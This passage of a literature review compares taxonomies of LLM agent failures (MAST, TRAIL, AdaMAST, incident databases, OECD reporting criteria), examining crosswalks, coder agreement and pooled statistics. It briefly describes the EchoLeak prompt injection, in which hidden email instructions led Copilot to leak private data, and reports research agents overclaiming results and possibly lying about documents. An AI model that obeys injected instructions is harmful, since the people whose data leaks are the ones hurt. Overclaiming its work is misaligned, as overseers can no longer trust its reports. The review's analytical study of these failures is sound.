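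Repaired faults let researchers identify causes with fair certainty without injecting errors themselves. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) studies database faults rather than agent failures, and most of its cases are injected. But it also uses real repairs found in public code repositories, keeping a case only if the problem appears before the repair and disappears after it. The same test would work for agents whose developers publish their fixes, although it would miss failures that nobody noticed or managed to repair.

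## What happens when findings from different taxonomies are combined

One way to combine findings from studies that use different taxonomies is a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy onto those of another. Li and colleagues mapped their 65 failure types onto MAST's 14 modes. By their mapping, 63% of their GitHub failures and 67% of their records from research papers belong to types that have no counterpart in MAST. A researcher who translated this data into MAST's categories would therefore lose about two thirds of it.

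Translating MAST's modes into the 65 types works better than the reverse, because each mode corresponds to at least one type. Some detail is still lost, because MAST has finer categories for coordination failures.

### Why a crosswalk is itself a coding task

Li and colleagues also took a random sample of 50 failures and judged directly that MAST could not express 39 of them (78%). For the same sample, the crosswalk gives 33 (66%). The totals differ by only six, but the two methods agreed on just 36 of the 50 failures. Of the other 14, 10 were judged inexpressible only by the direct method and 4 only by the crosswalk.

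| | Inspection: fits MAST | Inspection: does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk: has a counterpart | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Crosswalk: no counterpart | 4 | 29 | 33 |
| Total | 11 | 39 | 50 |

Kappa is about 0.32. The first row matters most for combining data. The crosswalk gives a MAST mode for 17 failures, but on inspection only seven of them fit MAST at all. With so few cases, the true share that doesn't fit could be anywhere from about 36% to 78%. Even 36% would be enough to obscure most differences between categories.

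The methods diverge because a crosswalk treats every failure of a given type the same way. When an agent keeps retrying a failed call without using the error message, Li and colleagues count this as a failure of self-regulation, and MAST's step repetition seems a fair match. But ignoring a warning and moving on to the next step could also be a failure of self-regulation, even though the agent hasn't repeated anything.

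Whoever fills in a crosswalk is also a coder, because they read two definitions and decide whether they match. They need rules for that decision, such as whether a counterpart must mean the same thing or only overlap. Li and colleagues report how well two people agreed on the failure types, but give no agreement figure for the mapping or the inspection. Tool misuse alone makes up 14.9% of the GitHub failures, so changing the decision for that one type would change the 63% figure by about 15 points.

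Li and colleagues present the figures as a comparison of what each scheme can express under their mapping, not as proof that theirs is better. The number of crosswalks also grows quickly as taxonomies are added. Seven taxonomies need 21 crosswalks to connect every pair, and a field in which each system had its own automatically generated list, as in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, would need far more.

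### One codebook applied to two sources

If every study used the same categories, nobody would need a crosswalk between taxonomies. But Li and colleagues would still have found a contrast between research papers and GitHub reports, because they coded both with one codebook.

| What the coders recorded | Research papers (397 records) | GitHub (1,196 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| External tool or service failure | 2.8% | 26.3% |
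| Tool misuse | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Misinterpreted input | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Any failure at the execution stage | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| Any failure of self-regulation | 12.6% | 11.6% |

The gap at the execution stage is 46.6 percentage points. It stayed between 43 and 47 points when Li and colleagues reweighted the software projects, capped the number of failures from each, or dropped the ten largest, so a few projects with many failures can't explain it. It was 47.2 points when they kept only the 22 papers that report empirical studies of language model agents, so theoretical papers can't explain it either.

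How Li and colleagues found their cases may explain much of the difference between the two sets of percentages. They searched GitHub for terms such as "error", "timeout", "wrong tool" and "crash", which favours failures that leave an error message. The failures from research papers are those their authors thought worth discussing. Li and colleagues say their checks "cannot distinguish an unreported failure from an absent failure", and they decline to treat either set of percentages as the rate among deployed agents.

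Pooling the two sources makes this worse, because the result depends on how many records come from each. External tool failures make up 20.5% of the combined records, three quarters of which come from GitHub. The share would be about 15% with an equal mix and about 9% if three quarters came from papers. All three figures use the same definitions and coding.

Li and colleagues also tested whether their categories fit newer studies. They froze the codebook, repeated their literature search for July 2025 to September 2026, and found 12 suitable studies with 69 failure records. All but one record fitted an existing type. The exception was a case of "context collapse", which they consider a candidate for a new type.

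That is good coverage, but a scheme with 65 types and some general labels for unclear cases can fit most failures. No agreement figure is reported for these records, so we don't know whether a second coder would have classified them the same way. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports similar coverage for a quite different scheme. Annotators who had not seen the taxonomy described what went wrong in debates between agents, and 98.1% of the errors they described fitted one of its six broad categories. Two schemes can each cover nearly all errors and still disagree about which are most common.

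### Sixty categories in six clusters

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, are more hopeful about combining existing work. They listed the more than sixty error categories in 27 papers on agents and grouped them into six clusters: tool calls, planning under constraints, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety and security, and the validity of benchmarks. Several of the papers had drawn overlapping distinctions, which Albayaydh and colleagues consider better evidence for their taxonomy than the internal consistency of any one team.

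If the convergence is real, the published taxonomies may differ mostly in wording. But the three researchers did the grouping themselves, report no measure of how well they agreed, and acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently. Their search also shaped the outcome. They looked for papers on tool use, web navigation, planning, coordination and long tasks, and safety, and they included papers on benchmark validity. All of these topics except web navigation became clusters.

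The clusters also separate failures that look alike. ToolScan, a benchmark of tool-use errors, has a category for redundant repeated calls, which belongs to the tool cluster. Studies of long web tasks describe agents stuck in unproductive loops, which Albayaydh and colleagues discuss under long tasks. Step repetition is the most common label in MAST, which belongs to the coordination cluster. An agent that makes the same call three times could therefore go in any of three clusters, depending on which paper described it, so the clusters seem to reflect the topics of the papers more than the kinds of failure.

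One of the claimed matches looks mistaken. Albayaydh and colleagues write that MAST's three categories map closely onto their clusters for coordination and benchmark validity. MAST's verification category covers agents that stop too early or check their results badly. The validity cluster covers test questions that leaked into training data and tests too weak to catch wrong answers. Both involve checking, but a better test suite for a benchmark would not make an agent check its own work. Elsewhere, the researchers discuss MAST's verification failures under coordination, which makes more sense but puts all of MAST into one cluster and loses the distinctions between its categories.

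The overlap between schemes for tool errors is more convincing. ToolScan has seven error types and a separate scheme for web services has four, and both include choosing the wrong tool and supplying wrong arguments. But a tool call consists of little more than a name and some arguments, so two teams that study failed calls will almost inevitably find errors in both. The schemes differ on what happens after the call, since only the web services scheme has a category for misreading the tool's reply.

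Similar categories count as independent evidence only if the teams did not take them from each other. Albayaydh and colleagues describe the annotation processes as unrelated but do not trace which papers drew on which. Borrowing happens in this field. *AgentAtlas* (2026) adopts the nine AgentRx labels with small wording changes, such as "recovery failure" for an agent that does not respond properly to an earlier mistake. The paper acknowledges this, but a synthesis that included both papers could easily count the nine matching categories as agreement between two teams.

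Outdated figures can also spread from paper to paper. Albayaydh and colleagues report MAST's category shares from the April 2025 version of the MAST paper, as does *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*. Cemri and colleagues replaced that version in October 2025. A reader who saw the older figures in both 2026 papers might mistake them for two separate findings.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), which surveys much of the same field, divides failure taxonomies by their organising principle: the structure of the system, the stage of execution, or the life of a fault from cause to effect. It sorts whole taxonomies, while Albayaydh and colleagues sort individual categories into six clusters, so the two surveys don't contradict each other outright. But the division suggests that taxonomies disagree about how to organise failures as well as what to call them.

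### How much of a shared list each source covers

MIT's *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a larger body of work. It covers risks from AI in general, most of them possible harms rather than observed failures, and sorts entries from existing lists into a common scheme. The March 2026 version has 1,725 entries from 74 documents, and the researchers could place 1,506 of the entries in one of 24 subdomains.

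The median document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the mean is about 8.4, or 35%. Coverage ranges from one to 20. The typical document has not become much broader as the collection has grown. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, earlier gave an average of 34% for a version with 23 subdomains. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the collection began with 43 frameworks in August 2024, so it has since gained 31.

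These figures could overstate the fragmentation. Some documents are narrow on purpose, and one, on risks from interacting AI systems, covers a single subdomain. The coders also assigned each entry only to the subdomain that fit it best, even when it touched on several, which lowers the number of subdomains counted for documents with broad entries.

The common scheme is not neutral either. Slattery and colleagues started from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks, which is one of the 74 documents, and extended it wherever entries did not fit. That taxonomy covers 13 subdomains, and two related documents by the same lead author cover 13 and 15, well above the median. All three would probably have covered fewer subdomains under a scheme that started from a different taxonomy. A single reviewer coded each entry, and nobody outside the team has tested whether other people would code the entries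 the same way.

The repository is useful for finding gaps and for noticing when one word has two meanings. "Privacy", for example, refers to a model leaking its training data in one document and to freedom from government surveillance in another. But the repository's subdomains are too broad to help much with combining studies of agents. Most of the failures in MAST and TRAIL would fall under "lack of capability or robustness" or "multi-agent risks", and a database error and a bad plan could easily share a label. Wang and colleagues object on more basic grounds to merging such lists with records of failures, because categories from threat models and syntheses describe what a system might do, not which breakdowns recur in use.

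### Three studies with different leading failures

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* finds that agents in failed debates mostly fail to recover from mistakes. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers 800 runs by research agents, and the most common problem is an error the agent knows about but doesn't fix. In the GitHub data, the most common failure is a broken external tool or service.

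| Study | Leading failure | Reported share | Share of what | Labels per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* | Failure to recover or correct | 94.9% | Failed debates of more than one round | Several |
| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | Known error left uncorrected | 82.5% | All 800 runs | Several |
| Li and colleagues | External tool or service failure | 26.3% | Single faults in GitHub reports | One |

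Much of the gap between 94.9% and 26.3% comes from how failures were counted. In comparing failed debates with successful ones, the debate study reports how often five of its six categories appear in the failed debates: 94% for recovery, 93% for consensus, 53% for coordination, 38% for tool and evidence use, and 35% for reasoning. These add up to 313% because a debate can contain several categories. If each category counts once per debate, recovery failures make up at most 30% of the category labels, which is much closer to the kind of share Li and colleagues report.

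The size of the largest category also depends on how finely a taxonomy divides failures. The 26.3% is the largest of 65 types, while the debate study's figure is the largest of six categories. If Li and colleagues had reported only their five workflow stages, their largest category would have been execution, at 77.3%.

The definitions explain another part of the difference. A debate that ends with a wrong answer contains an uncorrected error, so a study that allows several labels per case will find a failure to recover in nearly every one. Li and colleagues give each failure one type and locate it where the defect entered, if the evidence shows where. Under those rules, a broken service followed by a clumsy response may well be recorded only as a broken service.

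Some of the difference is probably real, because the systems can fail in different ways. The debating agents mostly answered questions from existing datasets, and not all of them had tools, so outages were unlikely to stop them. A research agent has to write up its work, so it can overclaim, and it did so in 78.1% of runs. Results also varied by task within the debate study. Consensus failures were especially common in question answering, while coding, finance and multi-step questions produced more reasoning and tool-use errors.

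Nobody has coded the same runs under all three schemes, so we don't know how much each explanation contributes. The first two studies may agree more than their category names suggest, since both find errors that an agent could have corrected but didn't. The GitHub study neither supports nor contradicts this, because its rules were not designed to count missed corrections.

### What researchers cannot add up

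A pooled rate requires counts of both failures and the occasions on which a failure could have happened. In the debate study, 3,543 of 7,300 tasks ended incorrectly, so readers can work out failures per attempt. GitHub has no record of the runs that went well. A researcher can therefore combine the two only by reducing both to shares of failures, which can't show whether one system fails more often than another.

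Overlapping categories can also lead researchers to count one event twice. Madvil and colleagues found a TRAIL run in which a model skipped a planned search and answered from its own knowledge. The annotators labelled this as both deviating from the goal and not complying with instructions, citing the same evidence for each. Anyone who adds up TRAIL's categories will count two errors for this event, while a study with one label per error would count one.

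Measuring a trend requires the same categories and similar samples at different dates. Research on agents' successes comes close to meeting this requirement. The evaluation group METR, cited by Albayaydh and colleagues, measured tasks by how long they take human experts and found that the length of task agents completed half the time doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The taxonomies provide no such common scale for planning failures. Li and colleagues sensibly kept their 69 newer records out of the main dataset and drew no trend from them.

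A failed replication would be hard to interpret. If a second team found recovery failures in only half of its failed debates, its agents might be better at recovering, or its coders might have read the definition more strictly or put the same behaviour in another category. In the debate study, agents that drift away from an answer can count as a failure of consensus or of recovery, depending on the role of the drift in the debate. Its annotators agreed fairly well at the level of the six categories, with an average overlap of 0.82 between their sets of labels, but another team would need much the same understanding of "role" to reproduce the percentages.

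Comparing remedies by how they change the mix of failures can be misleading. In the debate study, giving agents a way to retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, but consensus errors made up a larger share of the failures among systems with tools. If consensus errors occurred in, say, 80% of failures without retrieval and 90% with it, a reader comparing only those percentages would conclude that retrieval had made consensus errors more common. But the number of debates with consensus errors would have fallen from about 60 to 33 per 100.

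Remedies from different papers are also hard to compare. Cemri and colleagues improved a simulated software company by changing who could end a conversation, while Song and colleagues improved success rates by making the environment more informative. Each change addresses failures in its own paper's taxonomy. Without a shared set of runs, nobody can tell whether the two remedies would prevent the same failures.

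### What still accumulates

Comparisons within a single study can be combined most reliably, because both sides use the same definitions and coders. The effect of retrieval on the failure rate, for example, depends only on whether the answers were right, not on the taxonomy. Another team could repeat the experiment and combine its result with the original, even if it sorted failures differently.

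Documented examples also accumulate. One well-described case is enough to show that a failure can happen, whatever its frequency or label. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) shows the drawback of not using earlier examples. An early taxonomy for the author's own experimental runs omitted the failure modes that turned out to dominate those runs, although public taxonomies already covered related categories.

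Studies that share no categories can still support the same broad qualitative finding. The best candidate so far is that agents are poor at checking and correcting work. MAST has a whole category for bad verification, and the debate and research studies both report errors that agents could have corrected but did not. Shekkizhar and colleagues examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents represented different parties. They found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source, although agents sometimes reran a calculation.

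The studies vary in how strongly they support this conclusion. The debate study found recovery failures in 94% of failed debates and 37% of successful ones, while reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both. This suggests that recovery separates success from failure, and the successful debates were annotated without using their outcomes. However, the contrast is partly true by definition, since a debate that reaches the right answer has usually dealt with its errors. The finding by Shekkizhar and colleagues does not have this weakness, because it depends on what the agents did and not on how the run ended. It also comes from newer and stronger models than the debate study used, so the problem is less likely to be confined to small or outdated ones.

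Traces may be the most valuable thing studies can share, because later researchers can relabel them. Barke and colleagues have already coded MAST runs under the AgentRx categories. Li and colleagues have released their failure records and codebook, so another team could check the crosswalk episode by episode. Shekkizhar and colleagues have released their run logs, and they note that some distinctions depend on such records. For example, when an agent reports that nobody gave it a document, outsiders can't tell a mistake from a lie without seeing what the agent had access to.

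## Fixed lists compared with taxonomies built for one system

A shared codebook only makes sense if one set of categories can describe many systems, and several of the researchers who built MAST now argue that no fixed list can do this fully. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, July 2026) says that a list written in advance will miss two kinds of failure. Role-specific failures, such as a checker that approves whatever the solver produces, depend on the roles a system's designer created. Domain-specific failures depend on knowledge of the task. For example, an agent that answers science questions may produce a derivation that is numerically consistent but violates a law of physics. The paper's alternative, AdaMAST, uses language models to write a separate list for each system from that system's own traces.

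### How AdaMAST builds a list

Only the three top-level axes are fixed. They sort failures by where a repair would go.

| Axis | What a repair would change | Example from a system that solves olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| System | The software that runs the agents | The agents keep iterating without converging |
| Role | The job of one agent | The refiner does not improve an answer after criticism |
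| Domain | Knowledge of the task | The solver miscounts in a combinatorics problem |

The codes under each axis come from four stages:

1. A model reads a sample of traces and describes the domain, the agents' roles and recurring signs of trouble, such as loops.
2. It proposes codes for each axis. For the system and domain axes it starts from general expectations and keeps only the codes that the traces support. Role codes come from the traces alone.
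3. It merges duplicates, removes unsupported codes and fills gaps. In 203 recorded uses, this reduced the median list from 24 codes to 20.
4. Four model coders test the list on five other traces. They look for errors independently, settle which errors to count, sort them into the axes and then assign codes.

The pipeline accepts the list if the average kappa between pairs of coders reaches 0.75 at the level of broad areas. If it doesn't, the pipeline merges, adds or relabels codes and runs another round, up to five.

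As with MAST's 0.88, coders reached this agreement after building up shared rules and examples, so newcomers may not match it. A kappa for broad areas also doesn't measure whether coders choose the same code within an area. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures whether the codes are used consistently, not whether they are correct.

The list can also change after the pipeline has accepted it. In one experiment, a program repeatedly rewrote the olympiad system to improve its score, and over 97 iterations the list shrank from 36 codes to 16. A changing list suits a developer who wants to know what is wrong now, but it means code counts from the start and end of the run can't be compared.

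To compare four designs of this system on 655 problems, the researchers froze one list and applied it to all four. Even a frozen list fits best the system it came from. One code, for a wrong final answer from the checker, appeared eight times in the design used to develop the list and never in the other three.

### What an overlap of 0.14 means

The main evidence for local lists is that AdaMAST's lists for six domains have little in common. The domains are competitive programming, command-line work, science questions, mathematics, reading questions that need arithmetic, and a simulated marketplace. The researchers measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of codes two lists share divided by the number of different codes across both. If two lists have 20 codes each and share five, they contain 35 different codes, and the index is 5/35, or 0.14.

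The average for the six domains is also 0.14. The paper describes this as sharing "only 14% of their codes", which is easy to misread, since each list in the example shares a quarter of its codes with the other. The lists have between 13 and 44 codes, and these differences in length also lower the index. But if the shorter list in every pair were contained in the longer one, the average would still be 0.64, so length explains only part of the result.

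The breadth of the categories matters more.

| What is compared across the six domains | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| All individual codes | 0.14 |
| System-level codes only | 0.47 |
| Codes grouped into common failures, such as loops and format errors | 0.50 |
| The three axes alone | 0.80 |

The last figure follows from the published code counts, because three of the six lists have no role codes and all six have system and domain codes. The same lists can therefore look almost unrelated or quite similar, depending on the level at which they are compared.

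The result also depends on how the researchers decided that two codes were the same, and the paper does not give the rule. AdaMAST's lists for other tasks include "output format violation", "output format noncompliance" and "final output format noncompliance". Matching by exact name would count these as three codes, though most readers would see one. Matching by meaning requires judgement. For example, Albayaydh and colleagues put invented function names and wrong numbers of function calls in the same category, but another team could easily have kept them separate.

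The published overlaps don't fit the published code counts either. The command-line list has ten system-level codes and the reading list has four, so their overlap index cannot exceed 0.40 (4/10), but the paper gives 0.63. The researchers must have compared either different versions of the lists or something other than the codes they counted.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the matching rule. Its system groups failures that seem to have the same cause, without using a fixed list. When the researchers relaxed one similarity threshold, the same 1,244 failures produced 27 groups containing failures from more than one agent, up from 13. They also checked the groups' descriptions on held-out failures, but agreement was almost the same at both settings (89.3% and 88.5%), so the check offers little help in choosing between them.

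### Whether two lists for one system would share more

Low overlap between domains supports local lists only if two lists built for the same system would overlap much more. If two runs of AdaMAST on one system had an overlap index of 0.9, the index of 0.14 between domains would reflect real differences. If the two runs had an index of 0.2, most of the apparent adaptation would be chance variation in how a model names and divides failures.

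Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues built four lists for the same mathematics system from 5, 10, 20 and 40 traces, which gave 13, 17, 16 and 21 codes. They report how well each list worked as feedback but not how many codes the lists shared, although they had the material to compare them.

Studies of interviews suggest that the variation could be large. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, Jain, Suh and colleagues (2025) had three models each identify the themes of one interview transcript six times. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent, yet none of its themes appeared in all six runs, and only six themes appeared in three to five runs.

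Jain and colleagues also report an average kappa of 0.907 between Gemini's runs, but they cannot have calculated it from the same matching of themes. If a theme appears in five of six runs, only 10 of the 15 pairs of runs agree about it, and kappa can never be higher than raw agreement.

People's analyses vary too. In one of the 12 studies reviewed in *Prompt Engineering for Large Language Model-assisted Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2025), two researchers' themes resembled each other less than human themes resembled a model's. *Position* (2025), a paper on using models to analyse clinical interviews, recommends repeating the analysis with different random seeds and measuring how far the results agree. The same check would work for AdaMAST.

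*ProbeAgent* comes closest to a comparison of this kind for agents. Huang, Ma and colleagues looked at nine pairs of agents that differed only in the version of the model or in the harness, the software around the model. Four of these pairs shared at least one group of failures, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs. A single procedure grouped the failures of all the agents, so the difference can't be due to a model wording separate lists differently. This suggests that some failures are specific to a family of systems, though nine pairs is a small sample and one shared group was enough for a pair to count.

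Even if local lists really do differ, a general list could still cover their failures, because different local codes can be special cases of the same general category. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to errors by language models rather than agents. They built a single list of 17 broad categories from a sample of failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The list covered 95.2% of the 7,049 failures, but these came from the same sample used to build it, so new data would be a harder test.

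### Agreement with TRAIL's experts

AdaMAST's list for TRAIL allows a more direct test, because experts had already labelled the traces. Four model coders labelled 117 traces, first with TRAIL's 20 categories and then with AdaMAST's 29 codes, using the same prompts. The researchers grouped both sets of labels into three areas (reasoning, planning and system) and compared them with the experts' labels. Agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.516 with TRAIL's categories and 0.682 with AdaMAST's codes.

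Surprisingly, models recover the experts' labels better without the experts' categories. Narrower codes may be easier to recognise in a trace, and errors within an area don't affect the score. But the kappa of 0.682 counts a label if any one of the four models gave it. Kappa falls to 0.500 if two models have to agree, and to 0.307 if three do. TRAIL's categories have no equivalent figures, so we don't know whether AdaMAST would still lead under a stricter rule. AdaMAST reached 0.725 with quoted evidence, a round of discussion and a two-model threshold, but TRAIL's categories were not tested under those conditions.

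On TRAIL's 20 categories, the models' agreement with the experts was only about 0.34. Agreement between pairs of models was much higher, with kappas of 0.59 to 0.79 after discussion. A test based on agreement between models, like the one AdaMAST uses to accept a list, could therefore pass fine distinctions that experts would draw differently.

A model also matched AdaMAST's 29 codes to TRAIL's categories and found a counterpart for 28. It put six codes, including those for confusing two entities and for using the wrong point in time, in TRAIL's category for misidentifying the problem, and another six in the category for misinterpreting a tool's output. This counts against the claim that a fixed list misses local failures, since TRAIL's categories covered nearly all of them, though mostly in less detail. But categories with matching definitions may not be applied to the same cases, as Li and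 colleagues' crosswalk to MAST showed, and the 0.34 suggests the same problem here.

### Whether a local list improves agents

A local list could still be useful if it helps developers repair agents. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software-repair tasks. Two agents paused at set points to check their recent work against a list of failures. In some runs, one of them checked its work in free text instead.

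| What guided the check | SWE-agent, one run | Claude Code, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| No added check | 25 of 50 (50%) | 96 of 150 (64.0%) |
| Free-text reflection | 30 of 50 (60%) | Not tested |
| MAST | 34 of 50 (68%) | 101 of 150 (67.3%) |
| AdaMAST | 35 of 50 (70%) | 106 of 150 (70.7%) |

The gap between 68% and 70% is one task, too small to support a conclusion by itself. With 50 tasks, a result of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 81%. The Claude Code result is in the same direction, but the gap there is five successes in 150 attempts at the same 50 tasks. The SWE-agent results give some reason to think that checking helps, since AdaMAST solved ten more tasks than the agent with no added check, but almost no reason to prefer a local list to MAST.

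The best evidence for a local list comes from the automatic redesign of the olympiad system. The final design solved 87.9% of 655 new problems when the redesign was guided by free-text feedback, 89.5% when it was guided by MAST, and 91.9% when it was guided by AdaMAST. The difference between AdaMAST and MAST is about 16 problems. However, each figure comes from a single search, and another search with the same feedback could have produced a better or worse design.

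Lists from another domain help test whether a list needs to match the task. In one test, a model chose the best of five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. For one agent, it chose correctly 73.0% of the time with the list for those tasks, 74.2% with the list for olympiad mathematics, and 68.5% with MAST. The researchers explain that the mathematics list could do as well because this selection method can ignore unhelpful codes and rely on general features of a trace, such as the number of errors.

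When a model read the list directly to redesign a system for science questions, the list from the matching domain did best, at 37.8% against 35.6% and 33.3% for two lists from other domains. With 40 questions, the gap between the best and worst lists is less than two questions on average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends building categories from a system's own traces, but acknowledges that no controlled result shows that this improves an agent.

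### Local codes under shared upper levels

Local and shared categories can be combined if each local code belongs to a broader category that all studies use. AdaMAST's axes are too broad for this, and their meaning varies between systems. The list for command-line tasks puts stopping too early under the system axis, while the mathematics list puts stopping partway through a derivation under the domain axis. For Claude Code, which works as a single agent, the "role" codes refer to phases of work such as editing and verifying. If one system has a larger share of role failures than another, the difference could therefore reflect only how the pipeline used the axis.

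Classifying failures at the level of TRAIL's categories or MAST's modes is more promising. A developer could record that an agent confused two people with the same name, and other researchers could count it as a misidentified problem. MAST's list is already used well beyond the systems it came from. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied it to agents that manage IT systems, and three of the MAST researchers took part.

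Adding categories to a shared list can change the counts in the original ones. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in teams of agents, keeps MAST's three categories and adds two more, agent capability and error propagation. Under its rules, any failure that follows a failed action on the same puzzle counts as error propagation, even if it also fits one of MAST's modes. The shares for those modes are therefore not comparable with MAST's own.

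If the upper-level categories had stable definitions, researchers could compare, for example, how often two systems fail to check their work, provided they also used the same unit of classification and tested their coders on each other's traces. They could not compare the shares of local codes, because those depend on how finely each list divides a category. In an extreme case from *ProbeAgent*, the 264 failures in a fixed category called "incomplete" belonged to 163 different groups.

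Someone comparing two systems' lists also could not treat a missing code as evidence that a failure never happened, since the model may have merged that failure into another code or dropped it for lack of examples. To find out, they would have to apply each system's list to the other system's traces.

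## How incidents from deployed systems are recorded and classified

Applying one system's failure list to another system requires the second system's traces, which outsiders rarely get when a deployed agent fails. People who catalogue AI incidents work mostly from news stories, legal complaints and company statements. Their records cover harms that no benchmark contains, but often omit the details needed to identify a cause.

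### One incident with several sets of labels

The AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Its founder, McGregor, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that the work began in late 2018 and was modeled on aviation's archive of past accidents. By June 2026, the database held 1,505 incidents.

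Editors at the AI Incident Database give each incident a number and attach the reports that describe it. Other organisations can then label the same incidents under their own taxonomies and remain responsible for those labels. The database's *List of taxonomies* has three.

| Taxonomy | What the labels describe |
|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, from a research centre at Georgetown University | The kind of harm, and the sector in which it occurred |
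| Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) | What the system was for, the technology it used and the technical cause of the failure |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | The area of risk, whether a person or an AI was responsible, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment |

One incident in the database concerns a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the cause under the GMF method as "distributional bias". A coder using the CSET taxonomy would ask whether the remarks caused an injury or loss that others could observe. Both answers belong to the same numbered incident, so a researcher can compare them case by case without first mapping one taxonomy's categories onto the other's. Most studies of agents don't allow this comparison, because each team labelled its own runs.

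The labels cover only part of the database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed it when it had just over 750 incidents. The CSET labels covered 214 of them and the GMF labels 188, so at most a quarter had both.

### Ambiguities of time, number and cause

Paeth and colleagues looked for incidents that are hard to record under the database's own editing rules. One is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the decisions and, because many children went into foster care, when the harm ended. Editors could record one long incident or a separate one for every family, and their choice would considerably change a chart of incidents per year.

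Other incidents are hard to count because the same system fails repeatedly. The database has one entry for a Tesla whose sudden braking allegedly caused a pile-up in a tunnel, and another for a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A third covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, but in a count of entries it has the same weight as the moon error. The editors have proposed recording near-identical events as "variants" of a known incident, which would help with chatbots, where even a rare error can affect thousands of users.

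The cause may also be uncertain. An AI system caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, and Paeth and colleagues point out that the evidence for this may be impossible to obtain. Even the developer may lack it if nobody kept the logs. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's 365 Copilot described by Ezell and colleagues, illustrates the problem. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private information. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden instructions from the user's own, or it may have recognised them and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues would classify the first as an error of understanding and the second, presumably, as an error of decision-making, but Microsoft's public advisories don't contain enough information to choose between them.

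The GMF taxonomy handles such cases fairly well. Its coders mark each cause as "known" or "potential", quote the passages they relied on and explain their reasoning, so a later reader can upgrade or reject the label. The taxonomy is less useful when technology does harm while working as intended, as with a deepfake video made to mislead voters, because there is no technical failure to record.

### What is known about agreement

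Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between coders using the CSET taxonomy but did not remove it, partly because coders have different cultural and personal experiences. They give no kappa or other measure of agreement for either taxonomy. Intangible harms are especially difficult to classify, because a coder often can't tell whether such a harm occurred or only could have.

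Wang and colleagues do report how well coders agreed when using their own taxonomy, which they applied to incidents from this database and a similar one called AIAAIC. Two of them independently coded 139 incidents, and kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 depending on the failure mode. So coders can agree well even with only public reports. However, these two coders had revised the definitions together over more than sixteen rounds, so we can infer little from their agreement about how reliable the CSET and GMF labels are.

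### What public records omit

Even finding the incidents that involve agents is difficult. Wang and colleagues searched the two databases by product name, by the tag "agentic" and by words in the title. In a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not selected, they found 23 that belonged in the study. If that rate holds for the rest, the search missed about 230 incidents, a third as many as the 695 it found. Of 30 distinct incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both databases.

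Neither database records how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to stop for approval, whether anyone could undo the result, or who bore the harm. Wang and colleagues worked out the level of autonomy from the source reports. Autonomy was high in 54 of the 60 incidents where users had no chance to intervene in time, but in only five of the 54 incidents that involved unhealthy dependence on an agent. They rightly decline to estimate from these counts how common either problem is, but the contrast is visible only because they recorded autonomy.

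### The OECD's 29 criteria

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed a common format for incident reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, gathered 88 criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept 29, of which ten appear in at least three of the sources and the other 19 add further details.

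Only seven of the criteria are compulsory: a title, a description, supporting material, information about the person reporting, the AI system's relation to the incident, the severity and the type of harm. For the last three, the reporter chooses from a list of categories. The options for the system's relation to the incident include "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error", so a member of the public who saw only the outcome still has to judge what caused it.

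The system's name and version and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional. These facts would often be more useful to later researchers than the reporter's opinion of the cause. But many users don't know which version they were using, and requiring it could discourage them from reporting. Perset and colleagues accept that reporters with privileged access may need additional guidelines.

None of the 29 criteria specifically covers prompts, logs or permissions, although a reporter could upload them as supporting material. An optional criterion covers autonomy, which Wang and colleagues found missing elsewhere. But it records the system's maximum level of autonomy, while they coded the role that people actually had when the failure occurred. The two can differ, because an agent that can run unsupervised may still fail while its user is approving every step.

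### What to record when an agent fails

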